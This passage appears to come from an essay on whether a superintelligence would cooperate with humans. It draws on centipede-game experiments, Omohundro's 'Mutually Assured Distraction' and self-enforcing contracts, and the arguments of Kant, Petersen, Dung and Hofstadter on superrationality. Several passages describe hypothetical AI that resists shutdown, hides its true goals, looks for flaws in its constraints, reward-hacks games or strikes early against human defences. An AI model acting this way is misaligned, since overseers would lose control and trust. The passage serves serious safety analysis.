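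She fails only if the die tells her to pass in both games, which happens 1 time in 36 and leaves her with $96. Her expected winnings over the two games are $176. Waser put them at $336 in a comment, but that is impossible, since she gets only $192 even if the die never tells her to pass. The corrected figure is still more than the $160 from a rival strategy that a reader proposed. Ordinary backward induction would win her $5 over the two games.

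The host is using backward induction, so none of this refutes it. He looks ahead to move 6, works out what he can expect there and reasons back to his own choice. The contestant's credible commitment has changed what happens at the end of the game. If she could tear up the paper at move 6, she would take the $128, the host would know this, and the same reasoning would bring the outcome back to $4. Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, notes that the method proved especially useful for Thomas Schelling's distinction between credible and incredible threats. The same distinction applies to promises, and a merely spoken promise to pass at move 6 is not credible.

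Computer programs may be able to make written promises. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that play one round of the game after reading each other's source code. These programs can cooperate with one another but never cooperate with an opponent that defects. They don't need identical code, so the result does not depend on superrationality, Hofstadter's idea that identical reasoners should choose knowing they will all choose alike. The result is encouraging for dealings between machines but helps humans less, because they have no source code to show and may not understand a superintelligence's code well enough to rely on it.

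A commenter on Waser's post replied that LessWrong did not defend backward induction in such cases. Earlier discussions on the forum support this. In a September 2008 post, Yudkowsky questioned the textbook advice against playing TIT FOR TAT when the number of rounds is known. *[SEQ RERUN] The Truly Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a later thread about that post, includes his example of humanity playing 100 rounds against a "Paperclipper", an AI whose only goal is paperclips. One participant answered that a rational player should not assume the other is a perfect rationalist who assumes the same in return. Waser's puzzle is therefore a better objection to textbook game theory than to the views of the people he was addressing.

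### What chess players do

Waser also cited an experiment with chess players, whose work requires looking ahead. In *Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009), highly ranked players played the centipede game, and 69% of them stopped at the first move. Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a statistics tutorial, reanalyzes the data from 211 of these games. All 26 Grandmasters who moved first took the $4, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, the next title down. Only 7.5% of students stopped at the first move when they played a single game.

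Palacios-Huerta and Volij also ran a laboratory version in which students and chess players played ten games each. Games between students ended at the first move only 3% of the time, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013). They found that games ended at the first move ten times as often when students faced chess players, which would make it about 30%.

These results seem to count against the view that better reasoners cooperate more. The rise among students matters more here than the Grandmasters' perfect record. Meeting a chess player did not make students better at backward induction, so they probably thought a chess player was less likely to pass. If so, a reputation for flawless selfish reasoning lowers a player's payoff in this game, and a superintelligence with that reputation would have a reason to bind itself as the contestant does.

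But Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) got nearly the opposite result in *Checkmate*. They ran the game with the same payoffs at two American tournaments in 2008, and only 3.9% of 102 pairs stopped at the first move. None of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped there. The study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2011, so both results were in print when Waser wrote.

The team also tested whether their players could reason backwards at all. In Race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. About 57% of pairs found this solution at the earliest opportunity. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, the winning totals are the less obvious 1, 12, 23 and so on, and only about 13% of pairs found the solution that early.

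Fifteen people played both versions without a mistake. Together they had ten chances to stop at the first move of the centipede game, and they passed every time. People who had failed to solve either version until the end passed about as often. A failure to follow the argument for stopping therefore can't explain why people passed.

Given how others played, passing was also profitable, so a well-informed player would have passed out of self-interest alone. First players who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken. Only about 10% of games ended at move 2, so the chance that the second player would pass was far above 1/7.

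It doesn't explain the last move, though. Of the players who reached move 6, 37% passed and gave up $64 for an anonymous partner. One Grandmaster whose game reached the end explained, "This man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue." Levitt and colleagues note that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing to a draw in advance or to split the prize money 60–40 whoever wins.

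It is hard to say why the two studies differ so much. The American pairs also played Race to 100 together, which might have made them friendlier. But pairs who played the centipede game first, before the experimenters had mentioned any other game, stopped at once even less often, in 1.9% of cases. Perhaps the players in each place had different expectations of one another. A player should do whatever he expects his opponent to do, stop or pass, so both groups may have played sensibly. Either way, the Grandmasters' skill at chess did not determine how they would play.

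Other experiments suggest that the American result is more typical. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) reviewed the research on this game and found that people cooperate often except under certain extreme conditions, and that the payoffs are among the strongest influences on cooperation. Wang (2015) asked subjects what they expected their opponents to do. Subjects chose the most profitable move given those expectations less often in the ordinary game than in a version where passing creates no extra money to share. Many people seem to care about the shared gain itself, but a system could be superintelligent without caring about it.

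Skilled players may also abandon the textbook solution for a less friendly reason, which is to profit from an opponent's mistakes. *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2016) uses a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second mover can always win, for a prize of 200 units. The first mover gets 500 units for winning, which requires the opponent to make a mistake, and 50 for losing. Moving first therefore has the higher expected prize if the chance of a mistake is above 1/3.

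Players who had practised the game took this gamble significantly more often when they knew their opponent had not practised. In another version of the experiment, they inferred inexperience from watching the opponent lose to a computer, and exploited that too. The game offers no joint gain, so they were not cooperating. In the centipede game, an early pass by a very capable player could equally reflect trust or a plan to stop later, when the piles are larger.

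### What the power to stop is worth

In Waser's game show, trust pays because the contestant can commit herself credibly and because either side can end the game. How much she has to offer the host depends on when he can stop. When he moves first, he can take $64 at move 5, so she has to offer him more than that, and her strategy gives him an expected $69.33. If he could stop only at move 1, she could concede nothing and write that she will take the $128 at move 6. He would still play on, since the $32 she leaves him is better than the $4 he would get by stopping.

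The contestant also gains more than the host. Over both games she expects $176 and he expects $104, because she commits first and he can only choose his best response. The rules of the show forbid him to answer with a commitment of his own. A human dealing with a superintelligence might hope to be in the contestant's position, but the superintelligence would not be bound by such a rule and could commit first.

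If the superintelligence is the contestant and humans are the host, it has a selfish reason to make a binding promise as long as humans can check the promise and still stop the game when there is a lot to lose. It would promise them only slightly more than they could get by stopping. Humans would need to get this promise while they could still stop the game, because afterward the superintelligence would have no reason to make a new one, though a binding promise it had already made would still hold.

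## Steve Omohundro: how weaker agents might coexist with stronger ones

Waser's contestant could bargain because the rules let either player end the game. A superintelligence might not need to bargain, since it could take what it wants by force. Steve Omohundro wrote "The Basic AI Drives", a paper the optimists had to answer. In several talks between 2009 and 2011, he argued that force might not be worth using, even against some weaker opponents.

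Omohundro (2011) stood by his earlier warnings. His slides for an Australian talk presented the drives as theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, rational systems will resist shutdown and seek more resources. He added that this applies to humans, corporations and political groups as much as to AI. He therefore had to explain how agents that all seek more resources could still live together.

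### Three sources of cooperation

Omohundro traced competition to physics. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work) are limited, and what one agent uses for its own purposes is not available for another's. But agents can often get more out of the same resources by working together. In *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), a talk to an AI group in the San Francisco Bay Area, he named three reasons why two agents might cooperate:

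- Their goals have synergy, so that both gain from working together. Birds in a flock find food and notice predators more easily. In a lichen, the fungus provides water and support while the algae provide photosynthesis. Cleaner fish want food, and hammerhead sharks want clean skin.
- They can avoid "dysergy", his word for dealings that leave both worse off.
- One or both of them feel compassion for the other.

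In a 2008 talk to transhumanists, Omohundro used the cheetah and the gazelle as an example of avoiding dysergy. Both animals benefit from avoiding a chase in which the gazelle escapes, since it tires them for nothing, even though they seem to have nothing to agree on. When a cheetah appears, some gazelles leap four feet into the air instead of running. The leap uses up energy and time, so it is a believable sign that the gazelle is fast enough to get away, and the cheetah chases the ones that run. This spares only the gazelles that the cheetah probably couldn't have caught.

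Compassion would make a superintelligence benevolent for humans' own sake, but only if it is already among the machine's goals. A purely selfish machine would need one of the other two reasons to cooperate, synergy or avoiding dysergy. Synergy requires humans to have something useful to offer. Omohundro's most original argument was about avoiding dysergy, and how a weaker agent might make a fight not worthwhile for a stronger one.

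Omohundro thought agents can fail to cooperate even when they would all gain from it. In a talk in May 2009, he used an example from the economist Avinash Dixit, in which 10,000 people commute from Berkeley to San Francisco. The train takes 40 minutes. The bridge takes 20 minutes when empty, plus 10 minutes for every 2,000 cars. People switch to driving as long as it is faster, so 4,000 of them end up on the bridge and everybody takes 40 minutes. If only 2,000 drove, they would each take 30 minutes and nobody else would be any slower, saving 20,000 minutes in all. But then a train passenger could save almost 10 minutes by driving, so the bridge would fill up again, however clever the commuters were. Omohundro's remedies were higher tolls, licences to use the bridge, or an owner for it.

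### Mutually Assured Distraction

Omohundro used the term "game theoretic physics" for conflict between agents that can redesign their own bodies and are limited only by the laws of physics. His argument has four steps.

1. A superintelligence with no rivals would make itself compact and efficient. It would keep its parts close together to avoid delays, store little spare information and compute slowly enough to waste almost no energy. This design would be very vulnerable to attack.
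2. A superintelligence with a rival would make itself hard to read. It would spread out, act quickly and unpredictably, and take on a shape that is expensive for the rival to sense, store and predict.
3. The rival would do the same. Both would then spend resources on hiding and on decoding each other that they could have spent on their goals. Omohundro named this "Mutually Assured Distraction", after the mutually assured destruction of nuclear strategy.
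4. Since the conflict wastes resources on both sides, each has a reason to want peace.

The second step depends on the idea that physical fights between such agents are really about information. Omohundro (2010), in *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, gave the example of a defender who sees a projectile coming and can respond. He catches it and keeps its matter and energy, so he gains from the attack. Omohundro also proposed "energy encryption", in which an agent scrambles its stored energy so thoroughly that it looks like disorder to a thief, and only someone with the key can get useful work out of it.

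Suppose two equal agents each have 100 units of resources a year and spend 40 on conflict with each other. If they made peace and each spent 5 units monitoring the other, each would have 95 left instead of 60. But neither can safely disarm alone, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. To resolve this, Omohundro proposed that both sides reveal their source code, with proofs of how it will behave, and agree on limited surveillance and a constitution that guarantees rights.

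Distraction is a weaker threat than destruction because it ends once the enemy defeats the agent causing it, whereas a country losing a nuclear war can still destroy the winner. A stronger agent will therefore compare peace with victory, and not only with endless conflict. In slides from January 2009, Omohundro asked whether two entities of different power can coexist and whether cooperation has to be built in. He used computer science to answer the first question.

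### Why posing a problem may be cheaper than solving it

In computer science, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning a time that does not grow explosively as the problems get larger. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a reasonable time. If P does not equal NP, as Omohundro assumed, then some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly, but no method finds those solutions quickly in every case.

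Sudoku on ever larger grids is a problem of this kind. You can make a puzzle by filling in a correct grid and erasing most of the numbers, and check an answer by looking along the rows, columns and boxes. But finding the answer may take far longer. Omohundro thought a weaker agent could use this difference to protect itself, by arranging its structure in ways that are easy to produce but hard for an enemy to work out.

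An invented example shows how large the defender's advantage could be. The defender has 100 units of resources, and the attacker has a million. The defender also has a store of scrambled energy that would be worth 20,000 units to the attacker. The defender uses 1 unit for each binary digit of the key. The attacker can only guess keys, using 1 unit per guess, and on average has to try half of the possible keys.

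| Digits in the key | Cost to the defender | Average cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 512 |
| 16 | 16 | about 32,800 |
| 20 | 20 | about 524,000 |
| 30 | 30 | about 537 million |

With a 10-digit key, the attacker breaks in and makes a large profit. With a 16-digit key, breaking in costs more than the store is worth, so a rational attacker with 10,000 times the defender's resources still leaves it alone. If better machines later make each guess a thousand times cheaper, the defender can compensate by adding ten more digits.

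Defences like these would matter in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where an agent has no reason to spare a region it doesn't care about if exploiting it yields at least as many resources as it uses. A strong enough defence would make exploiting the region use more resources than it yields.

Omohundro also suggested that the weaker agent could pose a random problem and cooperate only if the stronger one solves it, which would use up some of the stronger one's computing power. This works only if the stronger agent wants that cooperation. Otherwise it can ignore the problem, unlike a lock on something it wants.

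### How much protection this gives

Assuming that P does not equal NP isn't enough to make the lock safe. It implies that any fast method will fail on some problems, but these might be rare. In the example, suppose a shortcut that uses 200 units opens 999 of every 1,000 locks. The attacker would rob nearly everybody, even if P does not equal NP. Cryptographers need the stronger assumption that someone can easily produce problems that are almost always hard. A superintelligence would also be better than anyone at finding shortcuts.

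An attacker may not have to solve the hard mathematical problem that protects a secret key. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, mentions a program that extracted a key from an apparently separate program on the same machine by picking up traces that the other program left in a part of the processor they shared.

Humans also lack most of the defences that the argument describes. We can encrypt a file, but not a wheat field or a reservoir. Our bodies are slow and easy to find, and we can't rearrange them to confuse an enemy. We would need machines we could trust to defend us against other machines, and we might not have time to build them. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro warned that a side that gets a powerful weapon first will be tempted to strike first. A superintelligence that saw humans preparing defences it could not later break would have a similar reason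 to act early.

The most serious difficulty is that destroying something usually requires much less knowledge than using it. Scrambling protects the energy from thieves, who can't use it without the key, but it doesn't protect the owner from somebody who wants the land. If the ground under the defender's store is worth 10,000 units to an attacker who can clear it using 5,000, the attacker will clear it, however long the key is.

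Omohundro came to describe the protection in more limited terms. In his 2010 slides, he already said that weaker agents can defend themselves only "within certain bounds". In *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, Omohundro (2013) explained that outside those bounds, an agent with too little matter or free energy can't defend itself, and an attacker with a large enough multiple of the defender's resources can win by assigning a strong enough part of itself to each small part of the defender. Between these extremes, he thought, a defender can survive for long periods against a superior attacker.

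He did not say how large the multiple has to be, but wrote that it would be important to find out. This is much less encouraging than the calculation with keys, where a few more digits make up for almost any disadvantage. The range in which the weaker side survives may be too narrow to include humans, since a superintelligence could keep acquiring resources until it had the multiple it needed. Even a defender that survives for a long time is still under attack, so it is not being treated well.

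### Cooperation between limited machines

Omohundro had another argument from the limits of computing, based on a theorem by the game theorist Abraham Neyman. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, backward induction leads both players to defect from the start. But to defect in the last round, a player has to know which round it is in. A machine with fewer internal states than there are rounds can't count that far. Such a machine playing against TIT FOR TAT can do no better than cooperate throughout.

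Real computers can count much further. Omohundro pointed out that *n* bits of memory give a machine 2ⁿ states, so 20 bits are enough to count a million rounds. He therefore suggested deducting points from the players for the memory and computation they use. With his payoffs, cheating in the last round gains a player 1 point, so in a game of a million rounds, a counter is not worth running if the deduction for it is more than a millionth of a point per round.

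In Neyman's solution for more complicated machines, the players begin by exchanging long coded sequences, and each keeps cooperating only if the other gets the sequence right. Remembering the sequences takes up memory that they could otherwise use to plan to cheat.

These results show that players can cooperate *because* they are limited, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that great intelligence leads to cooperation. The better a machine is at computing, the more easily it can run a counter and the more memory it has left for cheating. A superintelligence would not be too limited to cheat, even if the humans playing against it might be.

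### Agreements that somebody has to enforce

Solutions can be easier to check than to find, which may help humans more in making agreements than in fighting. It may take a superintelligence to find a proof that a program will keep a promise, but a much simpler program can check the proof. Omohundro noted that proof checkers are short enough for humans to write and inspect themselves. People could then rely on a superintelligence's code without understanding all of it.

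They would still have to know that the machine is running that code. In 2008 Omohundro observed that an agent does best if it hides its actual goals and convinces others that it has different ones. He also warned that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the hardware and the world, and that a system with a motive to break its constraints will look for places where the model is wrong.

A superintelligence also needs a reason to offer the proof, and Omohundro wanted social contracts to provide one. In slides from February 2009, he assumed a future with humans, AIs and hybrids of the two, only some of them designed to be cooperative. He wanted contracts that the participants enforce themselves and that survive malice, accidents, collusion and deception. He also wanted the contracts to preserve human values such as human rights and property rights.

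His simplest example was the rule of driving on the right. A driver who breaks it alone puts himself in danger, so the rule needs little enforcement, and Sweden had to move all its drivers across at once when it changed sides in September 1967. A rule that protects the weak is harder to maintain, because the strong may gain by breaking it. Omohundro therefore added monitoring, enforcement by groups and limits on how powerful any individual may become. He also wanted to punish those who fail to punish rule-breakers. This addresses a problem in Waser's community, where each member would rather leave punishment to somebody else.

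These measures can also keep a bad rule in place. Omohundro noted that some social contracts go against the preferences of every member. If people punish anyone who doesn't join in punishing, they may all keep obeying a rule they all dislike. A stable contract isn't necessarily good for humans, so its designers have to ensure that it is. This is why it matters that Omohundro listed the preservation of human values as a separate requirement.

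Omohundro did not think that benevolence would appear by itself. In 2011 he listed social contracts, monitoring and policing as long-term measures. Engineers would start with provable limits on what a system can do, such as reliable shutdown and a ban on using unapproved hardware, and work on its preferences in the medium term. Each generation of limited systems would then help design a less limited one.

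Some agents might also have nothing to gain from a contract. In *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012), Omohundro said that destructive agents are especially hard to negotiate with, because they want to survive only in order to destroy. Bostrom had suggested to him that even such an agent might accept a deal if it was unsure of surviving. The two sides would build a new agent to replace them both, which would protect one zone for the non-destructive side's goals and destroy things everywhere else. Omohundro thought the exchange would be very dangerous for both sides and offer many opportunities for deception.

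Otherwise somebody has to stop the destructive agent by force, and Omohundro thought that peaceful negotiation was much more likely to succeed if the enforcers could win a war. The enforcers would need more resources than their opponents just to match them, since safe systems have to respect limits that harmful ones can ignore. Humans who can't defend themselves would depend on enforcers that are stronger than the attackers and willing to protect them.

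## Kantian arguments: whether reason itself forbids mistreating others

Omohundro's contracts protect humans only if someone strong enough enforces them. If reason itself forbids mistreating others, a superintelligence might need no enforcer, because it could work out that it must treat humans well. Waser called his basic command a "Kantian imperative", though he defended it mainly by appealing to self-interest.

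Immanuel Kant argued that a rational agent can't consistently exempt itself from rules it wants others to follow, even when everyone else breaks them. Hofstadter argued that a rational agent should cooperate because others who reason the same way will make the same choice. His argument, unlike Kant's, depends on what the others are likely to do.

### The categorical imperative

Most advice depends on what you want. For example, you should keep your promises if you want people to trust you. In 1785 Kant proposed a command that applies no matter what you want, which he called the categorical imperative. Its best-known form is that you should act only on a maxim that you could also will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle you are acting on, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, though I know I can't". If everyone acted on this maxim, nobody would believe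 such promises and the trick would stop working, so the borrower is relying on other people to keep a rule that he breaks.

Kant thought that a moral law must hold without exception. A law based on human sympathy or human needs would apply only to creatures that happened to have them, so he looked for the basis of the moral law in reason, which every rational being has. If he was right, the law applies to a rational machine as much as to a person. He also held that nobody may treat rational beings merely as a means. The machine would then have a duty not to treat humans that way, however little power they had, because humans are rational.

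But a law can apply to agents who break it. Kant thought that a perfectly rational being would follow the moral law without effort, and that humans experience it as a command because their desires often conflict with it. The optimists' argument requires a superintelligence to be perfectly rational in Kant's sense, not just clever.

Kant's test is also easier for the powerful to pass. A false promise works only if most people are honest, but robbery by force doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. If every agent acted on the maxim "when nobody can resist me, I will take what I need", the most powerful machine would still get what it wanted. Kant's argument for helping others has a similar gap. He conceded that a world in which nobody helps anybody could exist, but he thought no one could will it, since everyone may sometimes need help. A machine that expects never to need help could will it. Kantians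 can appeal instead to the rule against using rational beings merely as a means, but then they have to show why an agent that values its own reason must value everyone else's.

Alan Gewirth tried to show something like this in *Reason and Morality* (1978). According to Armstrong, András Kornai has used the book as a starting point for research on AI morality. Gewirth argued that an agent can't act without freedom and well-being, so it must claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent, so it must grant the same right to every other agent. The doubtful step is from needing something to having a right to it. A machine can want to be left alone, accept that humans have the same reason to want this, and still interfere with them without contradicting itself. Similarly, a chess player can accept that her opponent has the same reason to want to win, and still try to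 stop him without being inconsistent.

### If Kant is right and Hume is wrong

Kant's main opponent on this question is David Hume. According to a blog post on the values of future machines (Oxford University Press, 2015), Hume's followers hold that a rational person changes a belief that doesn't fit the world, but tries to change the world when it doesn't fit a desire. In their view, the desire itself is not contrary to reason.

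The philosopher David Chalmers considered what this dispute means for AI in his 2010 paper *The Singularity*. According to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary on LessWrong, he reasoned that if Kant was right and Hume was wrong, a more rational machine would have better values, but people would have less control over those values. He still advised building appropriate values into machines and running the first advanced systems inside virtual worlds.

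Bostrom replied that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent without any desire, a strong enough desire could override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs. A machine might also be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires. His definition of intelligence covers only skill at reaching goals, so a superintelligence could lack any further faculty that full rationality in Kant's sense requires.

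This definition can't show what anyone will build, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on those who claim that Kant's argument makes superintelligence safe. They would have to show that a machine can't be an excellent planner without also having moral reason. People who worry about superintelligence want to know what a machine would do, and an excellent planner that isn't rational in Kant's sense is just as dangerous as one that has the same goals and counts as rational by some other standard.

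Armstrong thinks this very unlikely. He too uses "intelligence" to mean only efficiency at reaching goals. He says that anyone who denies that an efficient agent could have some particular goal must accept that no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world, that a human society with huge resources would fail to design one even after a million years of trying, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. They must also accept that a rich and highly motivated society could not pursue the goal effectively itself, which Armstrong says runs counter to everything we know about human nature.

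Armstrong also points to the variety of human motives. Great scientists have included the humanitarian Darwin and the vindictive Newton, and many ordinary people used to enjoy public torture. Some cruel people have been formidable planners, though a Kantian can say they were not fully rational. Armstrong concedes that his case is weaker for machines people could build than for agents that could exist in theory. He uses it to warn designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

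### Petersen's argument from coherence

Bostrom and Armstrong both treat an agent's final goals as separate from its skill at pursuing them. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubted that the line between them is so sharp. He mentions Christine Korsgaard's defence of the Kantian view that anyone who acts on a consistent policy is thereby ethical, and also Allan Gibbard's reply that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering. Petersen therefore didn't rely on coherence alone. He added some beliefs about agents and their goals that he thought any superintelligence would hold. His argument has six steps:

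1. Nobody can write out a complex goal in full. A machine told to maximise paperclips has to know whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody will be left to use.
2. The machine therefore has to learn its final goal. Learning requires a standard, and any standard for judging final goals looks like a deeper final goal. Petersen's way out is to use coherence as the standard, meaning how well all the agent's beliefs and possible goals fit together.
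3. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves.
4. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between an agent's future self and a separate successor that carries on its goals.
5. The same connection runs backwards. The machine's human designers are its predecessors, and it has to learn what they wanted in order to work out its own goal. It will conclude that they wanted useful paperclips.
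6. The designers' goals are connected in turn with other people's. The machine ends up looking for the most coherent way to combine everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly is ethical reasoning.

The third step answers an example that Bostrom took from Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom said that such a man might be irrational but still a superb planner. Petersen replies with Sharon Street's character Hortense, who has the same quirk. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, but she knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know the whole plan. This shows that Hortense plans badly, but it doesn't show that a machine that wants paperclips every day of the week does too,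 since its later selves will carry out its plans.

The fifth step is the weakest. An agent gains by cooperating with its later selves because they will pursue its present goals, but it gains nothing comparable by serving whoever came before it. In the comments on the LessWrong summary of Chalmers, one reader had already suggested that a machine might consider its creator's reasons for its instructions, and then humanity's reasons. Another replied that evolution made people value friendship, but that this gives them no reason to care about whatever produced them. Similarly, people use contraception even when they know that evolution shaped their desires in ways that spread their genes.

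Petersen's argument is stronger if the machine is unsure what its goal is and takes its instructions as an incomplete statement of what somebody meant. It would then have a reason to ask what the designers wanted. But a machine could also coherently fill the gaps in whatever way was easiest to satisfy, so its designers would have to make it care about their intentions.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and noted that the claims in his argument are much less plausible together than individually. If the six steps were independent, each would need to be about 82% probable to give 30%, and at 70% each the total would be about 12%. He also said his argument would not apply if people could exactly specify a simple goal, such as a clip of one particular alloy, shape and size, and that goal were enough to drive a superintelligence. In that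 case, he thought humans would be in serious trouble.

### Dung on moral ability and moral motivation

Petersen tried to derive good goals from reasoning about goals. Other philosophers start from moral ability. Müller and Cannon argue that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could too, and would recognise that making nothing but paperclips isn't worthwhile. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may have a common root, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, a superintelligence without moral abilities would be possible but unlikely. Leonard Dung answers these arguments in a 2024 paper in the journal *Analysis* (Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*).

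Dung replies that these arguments concern a machine's abilities, while the danger comes from its goals. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without being motivated by their conclusions. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it has the same reason to protect that goal as Omohundro's chess robot has for protecting its own.

One objection is that humans do revise their final goals. Dung replies that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. This doesn't fit cases like Ebenezer Scrooge, whom Petersen mentions, since Scrooge stops caring most about money and his love of it was hardly a biological drive. Dung also suggests that machines may differ from humans because a process separate from a machine's reasoning may set its goals.

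Dung's evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The designers choose what earns the reward, and he argues that a system can become excellent at maximising almost any reward. Game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as intended. If a reward counts as a goal, these systems pursue simple goals with great skill, which suggests that Petersen's exception could cover many real machines. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve the full range of difficult real-world problems from just any reward, and whether his argument extends to machines that learn in other ways.

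He also considers the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without some motivation to avoid it. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. On this view, the machine's judgment wasn't sincere, which, as Dung observes, "is not comforting". A Kantian who refuses to call the machine rational offers no more comfort, because the refusal does nothing to stop it.

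### Superrationality and the 5/7 threshold

Hofstadter's argument requires less of a superintelligence because it relies only on the machine's existing goals. In a June 1983 column, later collected in a book, Hofstadter (1985) imagined a letter in which an oil trillionaire invites twenty leading rational thinkers to play a game. Each must choose without consulting the others. Hofstadter compared their task to dividing 507 by 13. Schoolchildren work out the answer rather than choosing it, and all who do so correctly get the same result. Superrationality applies the same reasoning to the game. If there is one rational choice, all rational players will arrive at it, so each should ask which choice would be best if everybody made it.

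The same reasoning works with probabilities when players are only similar. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, let *p* be the probability that the other player chooses as you do, whichever choice you make. If you cooperate, you expect

3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*.

If you defect, you expect

1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

Cooperation is better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

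| Chance that the other chooses as you do | Expected points if you cooperate | Expected points if you defect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The calculation requires the other player's choice to vary with yours. Suppose a superintelligence believes that a human will cooperate 90% of the time, whatever the superintelligence does. It then expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, so a human who is trustworthy regardless of its choice gives it no superrational reason to cooperate.

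### Why causal decision theorists reject the calculation

Causal decision theorists hold that a rational agent should judge an act only by what it causes. In a single round, your choice doesn't affect the other player's, so the usual case for defecting holds even if the other player is your exact copy. On this view, the 5/7 calculation is mistaken because your cooperation is evidence that your copy will cooperate but doesn't cause it to.

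An example from Yudkowsky shows why the distinction can matter. In an imaginary study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. But a gene causes both the abscesses and the habit, and chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it. Avoiding gum because chewers often die would be a mistake, and causal decision theorists think that cooperating with a copy is the same kind of mistake.

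Oesterheld replies in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that the two cases have different structures. A gene influences the chewer from outside, whereas two copies choose alike because they carry out the same reasoning. If one cooperates, so does the other. Playing the game can't settle the dispute. If you cooperate with your copy and win 3 points, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you could have had 5 by defecting.

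Philosophers argue over the same question in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Fourny (2017) notes that taking both boxes fits the standard game-theoretic assumption that an agent's choice is independent of the past. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. So it is far from settled that a superintelligence would accept Hofstadter's reasoning.

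Even a machine that follows causal decision theory would have some reason to cooperate with copies of itself. If it knew today that somebody would copy it tomorrow and make the copies play against each other, it could commit now to cooperating, because that would cause all the copies to cooperate. This reason doesn't extend to its dealings with humans, because they aren't copies of it.

### How alike a human and a superintelligence would be

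The 5/7 threshold is demanding even among humans. When Hofstadter put a version of the game to twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Two of them picked at random would have made the same choice about 56% of the time, which is about what chance would produce given that split. Martin Gardner mentioned the "Kantian imperative" as a reason to cooperate, then reluctantly defected. *Superrationality*, a 2006 post on a transhumanist mailing list, cites the result as evidence against the idea, and adds that experts still weren't using it two decades later. But the result is better evidence that people don't reason superrationally than that they shouldn't.

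A superintelligence would probably have even less in common with a human player than Hofstadter's friends had with one another. Oesterheld points out that when you act for a particular reason, you learn nothing about how people who don't know or care about that reason will act. If the machine cooperates because of a decision theory that most humans have never heard of, it learns little from its own choice about what they will choose.

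A superintelligence would also be good at predicting people. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' replies and tells one of them, with near certainty, that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. That player's own choice now gives them almost no evidence about what the others will do. Real players seem to respond to such knowledge. In experiments he cites, 97% of people defected when told that the other player had defected, and 84% when told that the other had cooperated, but only 63% when told nothing. This pattern is usually attributed to bad reasoning, but it is also what we would expect from superrational players. A superintelligence with a good model of human psychology would be in the position of the player who has heard the prediction, so greater intelligence could weaken its reason to cooperate.

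Oesterheld shows how quickly the benefit needed to justify cooperation grows as the connection between two agents' choices weakens. Suppose each agent chooses between giving the other a benefit and keeping a smaller one. If they always choose alike, each should give whenever the gift is worth more than what it gives up. If they choose alike 80% of the time, the gift must be worth at least 5/3 as much. In general, the required ratio is 1 divided by the amount by which one agent's giving raises the chance that the other gives. If a machine's cooperation made a human's cooperation only one percentage point more likely, the human's gift would have to be worth 100 times what the machine gave up.

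### Who benefits from superrational cooperation

For reasons like these, Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters between agents on Earth. He applies it instead to a universe, or set of universes, large enough to contain enormous numbers of agents who can never meet. If your cooperating makes each of a billion distant agents 1% more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

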